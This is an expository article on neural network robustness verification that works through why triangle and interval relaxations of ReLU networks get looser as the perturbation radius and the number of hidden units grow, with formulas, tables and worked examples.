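# Why convex outer approximations of a neural network's outputs get looser with more hidden units and larger perturbations

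## Output sets, convex outer approximations and certificates

Neural network verification studies how to prove that a trained network behaves correctly on every input in some region, not just on the inputs tested. Its standard problem comes from adversarial examples, which differ imperceptibly from a correctly classified input but are misclassified. A verifier is a program that takes a network, an input and a limit on the size of the change, and tries to prove that no change within the limit alters the network's answer. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, explains that solving this problem exactly is NP-complete for the most common kind of network. Every known exact method takes exponential time in the worst case.

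Most verifiers that scale therefore reason about a larger, simpler set that contains every output the network can produce. If everything in the larger set is safe, so is the network. But the larger set may also contain unsafe outputs that no allowed input produces, and then the proof fails even if the network is safe. The gap between the two sets grows with the size of the input region and typically with the number of hidden units.

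### The network and its output set

A ReLU network alternates between two operations. An affine step multiplies the incoming vector z by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b, giving a = Wz + b. Each hidden unit then applies max(0, ·) to its own entry of a, called its pre-activation, so a positive entry passes through unchanged (the unit is on) and a negative entry becomes zero (the unit is off). A layer's width is its number of hidden units, and the network's depth is its number of layers. The last layer is affine only and produces one score per class. The network's answer is the class with the highest score.

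The input region is a box around a given input x. It contains every input whose coordinates each lie within ε, the perturbation radius, of those of x. For an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, a radius of 0.1 lets every pixel brighten or darken independently by up to 0.1.

The output set consists of all the score vectors that the network produces from inputs in the box. Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, call it the adversarial polytope. The name is slightly misleading because a polytope is normally convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, and this set generally is not. If we fix one on/off pattern for all the hidden units, every ReLU either copies its input or outputs zero, so the network is a single affine map. The inputs in the box that produce this pattern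 satisfy a list of linear inequalities, one per unit, so they form a polytope, and an affine map sends a polytope to a polytope. The output set is the union of these polytopes over all patterns.

*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) gives a small example. Two inputs range over the square from −1 to 1, and two hidden units have pre-activations −x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5 and −x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5. When both units are on, their outputs fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). When only one is on, the outputs cover the segment from 0 to 2 on that unit's axis. When both are off, the outputs are at the origin. The full output set is therefore a triangle with two segments extending from it to (2, 0) and (0, 2), which is not convex.

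A verifier can track such unions exactly, because a ReLU maps a union of polyhedra to another union of polyhedra, as *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2017) proves. But with n hidden units there can be on the order of 2ⁿ pieces, which *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (2021) compares with the single set that a relaxation carries forward. A hundred units allow about 10³⁰ pieces. Many of them will be empty for any given box, but finding out which is the hard part.

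### Relaxed sets and certificates

A relaxed set is a convex set that contains the output set. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) explains that a relaxation may add fake activations, which no real input produces, but must never leave out an activation that some real input does produce. The proof of containment goes layer by layer. It assumes that the relaxed set at one layer contains every activation the network can reach there. The next affine step preserves containment, and if the region that stands in for each ReLU contains the ReLU's true graph, the relaxed set after the ReLUs also contains every reachable activation. Repeating this argument through the remaining layers shows that the final relaxed set contains every reachable score.

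The margin over a rival class is the score of the correct class minus the score of the rival. The network classifies an input correctly exactly when its margin over every rival is positive. The verifier therefore minimises each margin over the relaxed set. If all the minima are positive, the margins are positive throughout the relaxed set, which includes every real output, so the verifier has a certificate for the whole box. When linear inequalities describe the relaxed set, as in Wong and Kolter's method, each minimisation is a linear program, which can be solved efficiently. A ten-class problem requires nine of these programs per input.

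Even solving these programs is too slow in practice because they have one variable per activation, so Wong and Kolter instead compute a lower bound on each minimum with one backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network. A certificate based on this lower bound is still valid, but the bound adds some slack beyond that of the relaxed set. They also search for the largest ε at which the certificate holds for a given input. This certified radius is never larger than the true distance to the nearest input that gets a different answer.

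A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if it certifies every true one. A verifier that uses a relaxed set is sound, at least in exact arithmetic, because the set contains every output the network can produce. (Li and colleagues note that floating-point rounding has made some supposedly exact verifiers certify false claims.) It is incomplete because the set can also contain points the network cannot produce. When it reports "not verified", either some input in the box changes the answer or the relaxed set was too big, and the two cases cannot be told apart from the report alone. The point that violated the margin may not correspond to any input, so there may be nothing for an attacker to use.

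Only a concrete perturbed input that the network gets wrong can prove that the network is not robust. The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly adjusts the input to increase the network's error and moves it back into the box whenever it strays outside. A failed search doesn't prove robustness, as Zhao points out, since it may have missed a better perturbation. Robustness therefore remains unknown for inputs that the attack fails to break and the verifier fails to certify. Theory also limits how far an efficient verifier can shrink this group. According to Li and colleagues, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee a certified radius that is always at least some fixed fraction of the true one.

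### Interval bounds and the triangle relaxation

Every relaxation of this family starts from pre-activation bounds: numbers ℓ and u such that the unit's pre-activation a stays between them over the whole input box. If ℓ is at least zero the unit is on throughout, and if u is at most zero it is off throughout. Such a unit is stable, and it needs no relaxing, because over the box it is simply a copy or a zero. A unit with ℓ < 0 < u is unstable. The definition refers to the bounds that the verifier has, so a unit that in fact never switches still counts as unstable when the verifier's bounds are too wide to show it. (Mao and colleagues reserve the word for units that really do switch.)

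Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the bounding method that needs the least computation, on the same order as running the network. It is a complete relaxation by itself, though a crude one. It carries one interval per unit through the network. To get the lower bound on the next pre-activation, it uses the lower end of each incoming interval where the weight is positive and the upper end where the weight is negative. It does the reverse for the upper bound. At the ReLU, it clips both ends at zero. IBP ignores all dependence between units. Suppose two hidden units both compute x + 2 for x between −1 and 1, so that each lies between 1 and 3, and a unit in the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but IBP gives bounds of −2 and 2, even though both hidden units are stable.

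The triangle relaxation keeps the link between a unit's input and its output. For an unstable unit with output z it replaces the equation z = max(0, a) by three inequalities:

- z ≥ 0
- z ≥ a
- z ≤ u(a − ℓ)/(u − ℓ)

The first two bound z from below by the ReLU's graph. The third is the straight line between the ends of the graph, (ℓ, 0) and (u, u). In the plane of a and z they enclose a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the graph between ℓ and u. For a stable unit, the relaxation uses the exact equation, z = a or z = 0. It returns exactly 0 in the subtraction example because it keeps both units as exact functions of the same x. When every unit is stable, the network is affine on the box, so the output set is a single convex polytope and the relaxed set equals it.

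The triangle is the smallest convex relaxation of a unit when only the range of its pre-activation a is known. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) note in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that the optimal relaxation of a single nonlinearity is not the optimal relaxation of the whole network. Mao and colleagues give an example with one unstable unit. Let two inputs each range from 0 to 1, which is a box of radius ½ around (½, ½), and let the network compute the larger of them as x₂ + z, where z = max(0, a) and a = x₁ − x₂. Since a ranges from −1 to 1, the triangle allows z to be as large as ½(x₁ − x₂ + 1). At x₁ = x₂ = 1 it therefore allows z = ½ and an output of 1.5, although the true output never exceeds 1. When x₂ = 1, a cannot be positive, so the unit is off, but a relaxation that involves only a and z cannot represent this dependence on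 x₂. Relaxations that treat several units or inputs jointly, which *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) compares with unit-by-unit relaxations, can remove some of this excess.

### Where convexity costs something and where it does not

In classification, if all the real outputs are safe, a verifier can replace the non-convex output set with its convex hull (the smallest convex set containing it) without adding any unsafe points. The scores for which the correct class beats one particular rival form a half-space, which is all the points on one side of a flat boundary. The scores for which it beats every rival form an intersection of half-spaces, which is convex. This safe region therefore contains the convex hull of any set of safe outputs. So if the relaxed set contains unsafe points when every real output is safe, its convexity alone is not the cause.

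Replacing the output set with its convex hull leaves the worst-case margin exactly the same, as well as the verdict. Any point of the hull is a weighted average of real outputs. Because the margin is linear in the scores, the margin at that point is the same weighted average of the real outputs' margins, so it cannot be lower than the lowest of them. Mao and colleagues similarly observe that a relaxation that took the convex hull of the network's entire input-output map in a single step would give exact bounds. No one can compute that hull efficiently, since otherwise verification would not be hard.

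(The argument does need a convex safe region. If a controller may steer left or right around an obstacle but not straight at it, filling in between two safe outputs creates an unsafe one.)

The harmful part of the relaxed set is the part outside the hull, which arises because the verifier relaxes hidden layers. Hidden activations pass through further ReLUs, and after a nonlinear step the value at a midpoint can be lower than the values at both ends. The triangle with two whiskers is an example. Suppose the rest of the network uses four more ReLUs to compute |z₁ − 1| + |z₂ − 1| from the two hidden outputs, z₁ and z₂, and the result is read as a margin. The smallest margin over the real hidden activations is 1, so the network is safe. But the convex hull of those activations includes (1, 1), the midpoint between the whisker tips, where the margin is 0. Mao and colleagues prove that constraints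 derived from the later layers cannot remove this false point once it is included. No verifier that relaxes this network one layer at a time can certify it, however precisely it handles each layer, and scaling up the output weights makes the error arbitrarily large.

The triangle relaxation adds a second source of excess because it is looser than the convex hull of a hidden layer. In the example of the larger of two numbers, the output is linear in the hidden layer, so the layer's hull would give the exact answer. The whole error of 0.5 comes from relaxing the one unstable unit in isolation.

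### Four measures of looseness

When people call a bound loose, they may mean any of four quantities, and these can conflict on the same network.

The tightness ratio is the width of an output's true range divided by the width of its computed range. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) defines it for interval bounds on networks without ReLUs, but it also makes sense for any network and any relaxation. A ratio of 1 means the computed range is exact, and a ratio near 0 means it is almost all excess. For the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1, the true range is 0 to 1. The triangle relaxation gives 0 to 1.5, a ratio of two thirds, and interval bounds give 0 to 2, a ratio of one half. Rescaling the output weights does not change the ratio, so it is convenient for comparing networks. But it treats each output separately, while certificates depend on differences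 between outputs. If one score s varies from 0 to 1 and a rival score is always s − 0.5, the margin is always 0.5, yet a verifier that uses only the two exact ranges has to allow for a margin of −0.5.

The gap in the worst-case margin is the true minimum of the margin over the box minus the minimum over the relaxed set. It is never negative, because minimising over a larger set cannot raise the minimum. The certificate succeeds when the true worst-case margin exceeds this gap. For example, if the rival's score is the larger of the two inputs and the correct class has a constant score of 1.2, the true worst-case margin is 0.2, but the triangle relaxation gives −0.3 and the certificate fails. If the constant is 1.6 instead, the gap is still 0.5, but the relaxation gives 0.1 and the certificate succeeds.

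The gap also depends on the direction in which the output is bounded. If the correct class's score is instead the larger of the two inputs, the verifier needs the minimum of that score, which the same triangle gives exactly. An unstable unit therefore does not always make the bound loose. *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2020) gives a network with two unstable units where the real network attains the worst point of the relaxed problem.

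A third option is to fix a single input and measure how far the relaxed outputs at that input can be from the real one. *Tightened Convex Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification* (2020) formulates the relaxed network as a set of allowed input-output pairs, so one input can have many outputs. In the running example, the distance is 0 at the input (1, 0), where the triangle has narrowed to a point, and reaches 0.5 at both (1, 1) and (½, ½). At (1, 1), the false outputs run from 1 to 1.5 and raise the computed maximum. At (½, ½), they run from ½ to 1, but the network produces all of these values at other inputs in the box, so they do not raise the maximum. A large distance at one input is therefore weak evidence about the worst-case margin.

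The last of the four measures is the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. It is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the attack fails to break, minus the share that the verifier certifies. This gap is the easiest of the four to obtain, since it needs no exact computation, but probably the hardest to interpret. It depends on both the looseness of the verifier and the weakness of the attack, and it counts an input only when its margin bound falls on the wrong side of zero.

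The gap between the share of test inputs on which a network withstands PGD and the share the verifier certifies can be small even when the bounds are loose. Wong and Kolter report results for two ordinarily trained networks. On a human activity recognition task with ε = 0.05, a network with one hidden layer of 500 units withstood PGD on 36.2% of test inputs, and the verifier certified 18.4%. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.1, a deeper convolutional network withstood PGD on 18.3%, and the verifier certified none. Both gaps are about 18 percentage points, although the verifier certified about half of the inputs that withstood PGD on the first task and none on the second. The second gap was small only because so few inputs withstood the attack. If PGD succeeded on every test input, the gap would be zero however loose the bounds were.

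## One hidden unit and a growing perturbation radius

None of these measures has a simple formula in terms of ε for a whole network, but the error of the triangle relaxation does for a single unit in the first hidden layer. Much of the effect of radius is already visible in that case.

### The threshold and the gap

Let the unit's pre-activation be a = w·x + b, and let c be its value at the centre of the box. Moving input i by up to ε changes a by up to ε|wᵢ|. In a box, all the inputs can move in their worst directions at once, so these changes add up. With d inputs, a takes every value from c − r to c + r, where

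r = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|).

The pre-activation bounds are therefore ℓ = c − r and u = c + r, and they are exact for a first-layer unit. Wong and Kolter's method starts from the same bounds as IBP and gives tighter ones only from the second layer on.

The unit is unstable when ℓ < 0 < u, which means r > |c|. Its relaxation is exact up to a threshold perturbation radius, which equals |c| divided by the sum of the unit's absolute weights.

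Past the threshold, the ReLU's graph runs along the two lower sides of the triangle, so all the error lies above the graph. To the left of a = 0 the graph is flat while the upper line climbs away from it. To the right the graph has slope 1, which is steeper than the line, and the two close up again. The vertical gap is therefore largest at the kink, a = 0, where it equals

−uℓ/(u − ℓ) = (r + c)(r − c)/(2r) = (r² − c²)/(2r).

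The triangle has a horizontal side from ℓ to 0 and a height of u, so its area is −uℓ/2 = (r² − c²)/2. Neither formula depends on the sign of c, so a unit that is mostly on and a unit that is mostly off have the same gap if they are equally far from zero at the centre.

Above the threshold r = |c|, the gap is r/2 − c²/(2r), and its slope with respect to r is ½ + c²/(2r²). The slope jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, then falls back towards ½. The gap therefore grows fastest just after the unit becomes unstable, when it roughly equals the overshoot r − |c|. Far beyond the threshold, the c² term hardly matters and the gap is close to r/2. As a fraction of r, the gap is ½(1 − c²/r²), which rises from 0 towards a limit of ½. It reaches ⅜, three quarters of that limit, when r is twice the threshold.

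The table is for a unit with c = 1 and weights whose absolute values sum to 10, so r = 10ε and the threshold is ε = 0.1. The last column gives the area of the interval-bound box around the same piece of the graph.

| ε | ℓ, u | Largest gap | Gap ÷ r | Triangle area | Box area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.15 | −0.5, 2.5 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.625 | 7.5 |
| 0.25 | −1.5, 3.5 | 1.05 | 0.42 | 2.625 | 17.5 |
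| 0.5 | −4, 6 | 2.4 | 0.48 | 12 | 60 |

As the radius increases from 0.1 to 0.15, the gap grows by about 0.083 for each 0.01 of radius. From 0.25 to 0.5, it grows by 0.054 per 0.01, close to the eventual rate of 0.05.

The unit contributes at most the gap times the magnitude of its outgoing weight to the output error, and it can contribute less. If the output depends only on this unit, the triangle gives its exact range, because a linear function of a and z reaches its maximum and minimum over the triangle at corners, and all three corners lie on the ReLU's graph. Errors appear when the output also depends on the inputs in a way that a does not capture. For example, the network that computes the larger of two inputs has c = 0 and r = 1 when each input ranges from 0 to 1, and its output error is the full gap of ½.

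### Boxes and single lower lines

*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* describes interval bounds, which allow z to be anything between max(0, ℓ) and max(0, u), whatever a is. For an unstable unit, this is a box of width 2r and height r + c, with area 2r(r + c). The triangle covers a fraction (r − c)/(4r) of the box. In the example, this fraction is zero at the threshold, 8% at ε = 0.15 and 20% at ε = 0.5, and it approaches a quarter as ε grows.

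The sign of c does matter for the box. If the unit is on throughout, the box is a square of side 2r, and its error grows as soon as ε exceeds zero. If the unit is off throughout, the box has no height and is exact. With c = −1 instead of 1, the box in the example would have area 0 at ε = 0.1 and 1.5 at ε = 0.15. So interval bounds have a threshold only for units that are off at ε = 0, whereas the triangle has one for both kinds.

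Many fast verifiers use a relaxation between the triangle and the box, which keeps the upper line but replaces the two lower sides with a single line z ≥ αa. With one linear bound on each side, they can substitute one layer's bounds into another's without solving a linear program. Any α from 0 to 1 is sound. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes how DeepPoly, a widely used verifier of this type, picks whichever of α = 0 and α = 1 encloses less area. *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) proves that this choice minimizes the area, with α = 1 when u is at least |ℓ| and α = 0 otherwise.

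The smallest such region has area r(r − |c|). Just past the threshold this is almost the same as the triangle's area, and for large r it approaches twice as much. In the example it is 0.75 at ε = 0.15, against 0.625 for the triangle, and 20 at ε = 0.5, against 12. Wong and Kolter's fast bound uses a different slope, α = u/(u − ℓ), which makes the lower line parallel to the upper one. The vertical distance between the lines is then (r² − c²)/(2r) at every value of a, whereas the triangle has that height only at the kink, so the area is exactly twice the triangle's at every radius. None of these choices moves the threshold, but the area they add to the triangle grows with the radius.

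### From one unit to a layer

Each unit in a layer has its own threshold, so the share of unstable units at a given ε is the share whose thresholds lie below ε. As ε grows, more units become unstable, and the gaps of those already unstable get larger. Wong and Kolter give the same two reasons why their bound weakens at larger radii.

How suddenly this happens depends on how the centres are spread, relative to the weights. Suppose that every unit in a layer has |c| = 1 and absolute weights summing to 10. Nothing happens up to ε = 0.1, and then the whole layer becomes unstable at once. Now suppose instead that the units have equal weight sums and that their centres are spread evenly on both sides of zero. The number of unstable units then grows in proportion to ε from the start. The average gap among them is r/3, which is also proportional to ε. Averaged over the whole layer, stable units included,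 the gap therefore grows with the square of ε, and doubling a small radius quadruples it. (How the individual errors add up at the output is a separate question, which depends on the outgoing weights.)

Real centres probably lie somewhere between these extremes. Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, a preliminary preprint, analyses a layer without biases when the input at the centre of the box is itself random, with independent standard normal coordinates. The centre c of a unit then follows a normal distribution whose standard deviation is the Euclidean length of its weight vector, ‖w‖₂. Let κ be the sum of the unit's absolute weights divided by ‖w‖₂, and let t = εκ, so that t is r measured in standard deviations of c. Tang proves that the expected gap is at least

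‖w‖₂ (Φ(t) − ½)(t − 1/t),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Tang states this for the relaxation with parallel lines, where the gap is also the error in the unit's own lower bound, but the vertical gap of the triangle has the same formula.

The expected gap is positive at every radius above zero, although the bound is positive only for t > 1. The expected gap exceeds the bound by exactly ‖w‖₂φ(t), where φ is the standard normal density. With ‖w‖₂ = 1, the expected gap is 0.065 at t = ½, 0.24 at t = 1 and 0.77 at t = 2, while the share of unstable units rises from 38% to 68% to 95%. The first doubling of the radius multiplies the expected gap by 3.7 and the second by 3.2. Once nearly all the units are unstable, doubling the radius again roughly doubles the gap.

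Unstable units also slow down exact methods. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) points out that the worst-case search doubles with each additional unstable ReLU, so making ten of them stable cuts it by a factor of about a thousand. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) reports results that look like many thresholds being crossed within a narrow range of radii. For a network that predicts the state of a small power grid, the share of grid nodes it could verify as safe fell from 54.5% at ε = 0.02 to 2.2% at ε = 0.05, and to none at ε = 0.1. Verification time rose from 5.1 seconds at ε = 0.01 to 72.7 seconds at ε = 0.1, which the paper attributes to a rapid increase in unstable ReLUs. The timings are better evidence for the threshold account than the verified share, because some nodes may have become unsafe at the larger radii, and the share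 would then have fallen under an exact verifier too.

### When the radius makes no relative difference

A larger radius also enlarges the true output set, so the gap can grow without the tightness ratio getting worse. In one limiting case, the ratio stays constant.

If the network has no biases and the box is centred on the origin, changing ε does not change the tightness ratio. Multiplying ε by a positive number k multiplies every input in the box by k. Since max(0, ka) = k·max(0, a), every activation and output is also multiplied by k, so the true output set grows by a factor of k. The relaxed set grows by the same factor. The first-layer bounds ℓ and u are multiplied by k, and the three inequalities of the triangle still hold when a, z, ℓ and u are all multiplied by k. The relaxed activations that enter the second layer are therefore k times the old ones, and the same reasoning applies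 to each later layer.

In this case every first-layer unit has c = 0, so it is unstable at any radius above zero, and its gap is always exactly r/2. No unit has a threshold left to cross. (It is not a case anyone would want to certify, since every score is 0 at the origin and all the classes tie.)

Real networks have biases and inputs away from the origin, but the same argument shows that multiplying ε by ten affects relative looseness in the same way as keeping ε fixed and dividing all the biases and the coordinates of the centre by ten. As ε grows, the network behaves more like the bias-free one around the origin, and its tightness ratio levels off at a value that depends on the weights and architecture. Increasing the radius therefore worsens relative looseness by making units unstable and carrying them further past their thresholds, but this effect diminishes as the ratio levels off.

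The network that computes the larger of two inputs shows the levelling off. Its hidden unit computes x₁ − x₂, so when the box is centred on (0.6, 0.4), c = 0.2, r = 2ε and the threshold is ε = 0.1. The true output range has width 2ε. Above the threshold, the triangle relaxation gives a range of width 3ε − 0.1. The tightness ratio is 1 at ε = 0.1, 0.86 at 0.15, 0.80 at 0.2 and 0.73 at 0.4, and it approaches ⅔ as ε grows. If the box is centred on (½, ½) instead, then c = 0 and the ratio is ⅔ at every radius.

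Interval bounds on this network get tighter in relative terms once the radius passes the threshold. Around (0.6, 0.4), their ratio is ⅓ up to the threshold, because they treat x₂ and the stable hidden unit as independent. Past the threshold the ratio rises, reaching 0.44 at ε = 0.4 and tending to ½, because the ReLU now cuts off part of the unit's interval. In this example, a larger radius therefore makes the triangle looser in both absolute and relative terms, but increases only the absolute error of the interval bounds.

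### The number of inputs and the shape of the perturbation

Because r contains a sum over all d inputs to a unit, it tends to increase with d. It grows more slowly than d because the usual random initialisation gives smaller weights to units with more inputs. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) works through the case of one linear unit. With weights of variance 1/d, a typical weight has magnitude about 1/√d, and the d magnitudes sum to about √d. The worst-case change in the unit's value therefore grows as ε√d. An earlier prediction of growth in proportion to d had not accounted for the smaller weights. The paper is about how much an attacker can actually change a network's output rather than how loose a bound is, but its result applies here because r is the worst-case change in a first-layer unit.

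With random weights and no bias, the standard deviation of the centre c is the root-mean-square pixel value, however many pixels there are. The contributions of different pixels to c largely cancel in an ordinary image, whereas the effects of a worst-case perturbation on each pixel all add up. So r/|c| typically grows as √d, and a fixed ε can move a unit's pre-activation further past its threshold when there are more inputs.

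For a handwritten digit with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, a fully connected unit with normally distributed initial weights has r ≈ 22ε, or about 2.2 at ε = 0.1. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, the standard deviation of c is at most 1, so on average at least 97% of such units would be unstable before training. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs, so r would be roughly 14 times larger at the same ε. Convolutional units in the first layer avoid this growth because each takes input from only a small patch. With a 3 × 3 patch in three colours, d is 27 whatever the size of the image.

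Suppose now that the perturbation's Euclidean length is at most ρ, instead of each coordinate having its own limit. The hidden unit's input changes most when the perturbation points along the weight vector, which gives r = ρ‖w‖₂. Wong and Kolter note that their bound needs only this change of norm, and *Fast Training of Provably Robust Neural Networks by SingleProp* (2021) describes the same substitution for another linear bounding method, Fast-Lin. The threshold r > |c| and the gap formula stay the same. At the usual initialisation ‖w‖₂ is about 1, so r is about ρ regardless of the number of inputs.

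Euclidean perturbations look much easier to handle here mostly because a ball of radius ε is far smaller than a box of half-width ε. The corners of the box are ε√d from its centre, which is 2.8 for the digit at ε = 0.1. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that the Euclidean radius ρ has to scale as ε√d to allow changes of the same typical size per pixel. With ρ = ε√d, r grows as √d again.

At equal radii, the box gives an r that is κ times the ball's, where κ is the ratio from Tang's analysis. It is 1 for a unit that depends on a single input and √d for a unit whose weights all have the same magnitude. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) apply the square of this ratio to the gradient of a whole network's margin to measure how many input coordinates the margin effectively depends on. They ran five verifiers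 on 225 constructed problems and two existing benchmarks. Where this number was small, the share of unstable units had little effect on how often the verifiers ran out of time. Timeouts do not measure looseness, since these verifiers can divide a problem into smaller ones when their first bound fails. Troxell and colleagues suggest that dividing works quickly when the sensitivity is confined to a few coordinates, which would explain how a network can have many unstable units and still be easy to verify.

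## Many hidden units in one layer

A wider layer usually has more unstable units, and the triangle relaxation adds a gap for each of them. The real output is also a sum over more units, but the total gap grows faster, so the bound gets looser in relative terms. All the units in a layer receive the same input, and no single input is the worst case for every unit, so their real contributions partly cancel. The relaxation's errors need not cancel, because each unit's error can take whichever direction is worse for the output.

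### Two units that cancel

Suppose that one input x ranges from −ε to ε and that two hidden units both compute ReLU(x). The output is the first unit minus the second, so it is always 0. Each unit has c = 0 and r = ε, and the triangle allows outputs between max(0, x) and (x + ε)/2. At x = 0, each unit can therefore output anything from 0 to ε/2. The relaxation links the two units only through x, so it allows the first to output ε/2 while the second outputs 0, and vice versa. The computed output range is therefore −ε/2 to ε/2. Interval bounds give the wider range −ε to ε.

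The triangle relaxation was exact in the earlier subtraction example because both units were stable. It is also exact here if the box lies on one side of zero. If the box is centred on x₀, the computed range is 0 until ε exceeds |x₀|, and then ±(ε² − x₀²)/(2ε), the gap of a single unit.

The approximation is also loose when the units differ. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, use ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −ε and ε. At the input (ε/2, ε/2), the real outputs are ε and 0. The triangle relaxation allows a whole rectangle of outputs at this input, with the first anywhere from ε to 1.5ε and the second anywhere from 0 to ε. Over the whole box of inputs, the relaxed outputs can sum to 3ε, although the real sum never exceeds 2ε.

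A unit has its largest gap only where its pre-activation is zero, and different units usually reach zero at different inputs, so the relaxation cannot always combine the largest gaps of all the units. But at the centre of the box, where the pre-activation is c, an unstable unit's gap is (r − |c|)/2, which is at least half of its largest gap, (r² − c²)/(2r). At this input, the relaxed output can exceed the real one by the sum of (r − |c|)/2 times the output weight over all unstable units with positive output weights. Units with negative output weights let it fall below the real one in the same way. Widening the layer adds terms to these sums, and enlarging the radius makes the terms bigger.

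### How the law depends on weight scaling

The next example is a layer of m cancelling pairs. Every unit has an output weight of size v, positive for the first unit of each pair and negative for the second. The true output is still 0. At x = 0, every pair can contribute up to vε/2 in the same direction, so the computed range is ±mvε/2. How fast the range grows with m depends on how v changes as the layer gets wider. The last three columns show the upper end of the range at ε = 0.1.

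| Output weight v | Computed range | m = 1 | m = 100 | m = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±mε/2 | 0.05 | 5 | 500 |
| 1/√m | ±√m·ε/2 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 1/m | ±ε/2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The error therefore grows in proportion to width, as its square root, or not at all, depending on the convention for the size of the weights. The middle row is the natural one for an untrained network, because the usual random initialisation gives weights of order 1/√m to a unit with m incoming connections. This keeps a sum of m independent terms with random signs at about the same size at every width. With random weights of size 1, the layer's output would grow as √m, and with random weights of size 1/m, it would shrink as 1/√m. The error relative to the typical size of the output grows as √m in all three cases.

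The relative figure is also the one that matters for a certificate. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by a positive constant multiplies both the margin and its lower bound by that constant, so it doesn't change whether the input is certified.

The pairs are an extreme case because they cancel perfectly and the tightness ratio is 0 at every width. In a layer with random weights, the units cancel only partly, and the looseness of the bound is harder to work out.

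### A random layer with summed outputs

Raghunathan and colleagues analyse a layer of m units with d inputs, each between −1 and 1. Every weight is +1 or −1 with equal probability, there are no biases, and the output is the sum of the units. For a unit with weight vector w, the pre-activation w·x ranges from −d to d, so the upper line bounds the unit's output z by z ≤ (w·x + d)/2.

The triangle's maximum follows in two steps. First put every unit on its upper line, which gives a total of md/2 plus half the sum of all the pre-activations. Then collect that sum by input. Input j contributes xⱼCⱼ, where Cⱼ is the sum of the weights from input j to all the units (a column sum of the weight matrix). The best choice of xⱼ is +1 or −1 to match the sign of Cⱼ, so

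triangle maximum = md/2 + ½(|C₁| + … + |C_d|).

A column sum adds m random signs and typically has magnitude √(2m/π), or about 0.8√m. So the second term is about 0.4d√m, which is much smaller than md/2 when the layer is wide.

For the true maximum, we can write ReLU(a) as (a + |a|)/2, so the real output at any input x is half the sum of the pre-activations plus half the sum of their absolute values. The triangle's expression is the same except that it replaces |w·x| for every unit with d, the largest value |w·x| can take. An input can reach d for one unit by matching the signs of that unit's weights. But the weights of different units are unrelated, so |w·x| for a typical other unit is then only about 0.8√d. With 100 inputs, that is 8, while the triangle's expression uses 100.

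An input can do somewhat better than this by compromising between units. To limit how much better, we can use the largest factor by which the weight matrix stretches any vector, which for random signs is about √m + √d. The input vector has length at most √d, so the vector of pre-activations has length at most √d(√m + √d). The absolute values of m numbers add up to at most √m times the length of the vector they form, so

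|w₁·x| + … + |w_m·x| ≤ m√d + d√m, approximately.

The true maximum is at most half of this plus half the absolute column sums. It is at least the network's actual output at the input whose signs match those of the column sums. The table gives both limits for d = 100, using typical values of the random quantities. The overstatement is the triangle maximum divided by the true maximum.

| Units m | Triangle maximum | True maximum | Overstatement |
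|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1,450 | 410 to 580 | 2.5 to 3.6 |
| 100 | 5,400 | 920 to 1,400 | 3.9 to 5.9 |
| 400 | 20,800 | 2,500 to 3,800 | 5.5 to 8.3 |
| 10,000 | 504,000 | 44,000 to 59,000 | 8.5 to 11.5 |

The minimum is 0 in both the real network and the relaxation, so the tightness ratio is one divided by the overstatement. It falls from about a third at 25 units to about a tenth at 10,000.

Leaving aside the column sums, the lower limit on the overstatement is md/(m√d + d√m), which equals 1/(1/√m + 1/√d). When m is well below d, 1/√m dominates and the overstatement grows as √m. When m is well above d, the overstatement levels off at a multiple of √d. The limiting value in this example is √(πd/2), or about 12.5, because with very many units the average of |w·x| is close to 0.8√d at every corner of the box. Interval bounds give a maximum of md, and the triangle lowers this by at most half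 here.

Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the triangle relaxation's maximum is always at least md/2. Their semidefinite relaxation, which is also convex, takes more computation and constrains the units jointly. Its maximum is at most γ(m√d + d√m) with probability at least 1 − exp(−(d + m)), where the constant γ does not depend on m or d. Because the semidefinite relaxation is sound, its maximum is never below the true maximum, so the bound applies to both. The proof uses the stretch factor much as above, showing that the semidefinite maximum is at most √d times the stretch factor times the length of the output weight vector. That length is √m when every output weight is 1.

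Exact maxima would be preferable to limits, but they are hard to compute. According to *Patience of Matrix Games* (2012), choosing sign vectors x and y to maximise yᵀWx is NP-hard even when the entries of W are ±1, a case called the Gale–Berlekamp switching game. A ReLU layer can encode this problem. If every unit with weights w has a partner with weights −w, the two outputs sum to |w·x|, and the largest total over the box is the maximum of yᵀWx. The triangle relaxation's maximum for the same layer has a simple formula.

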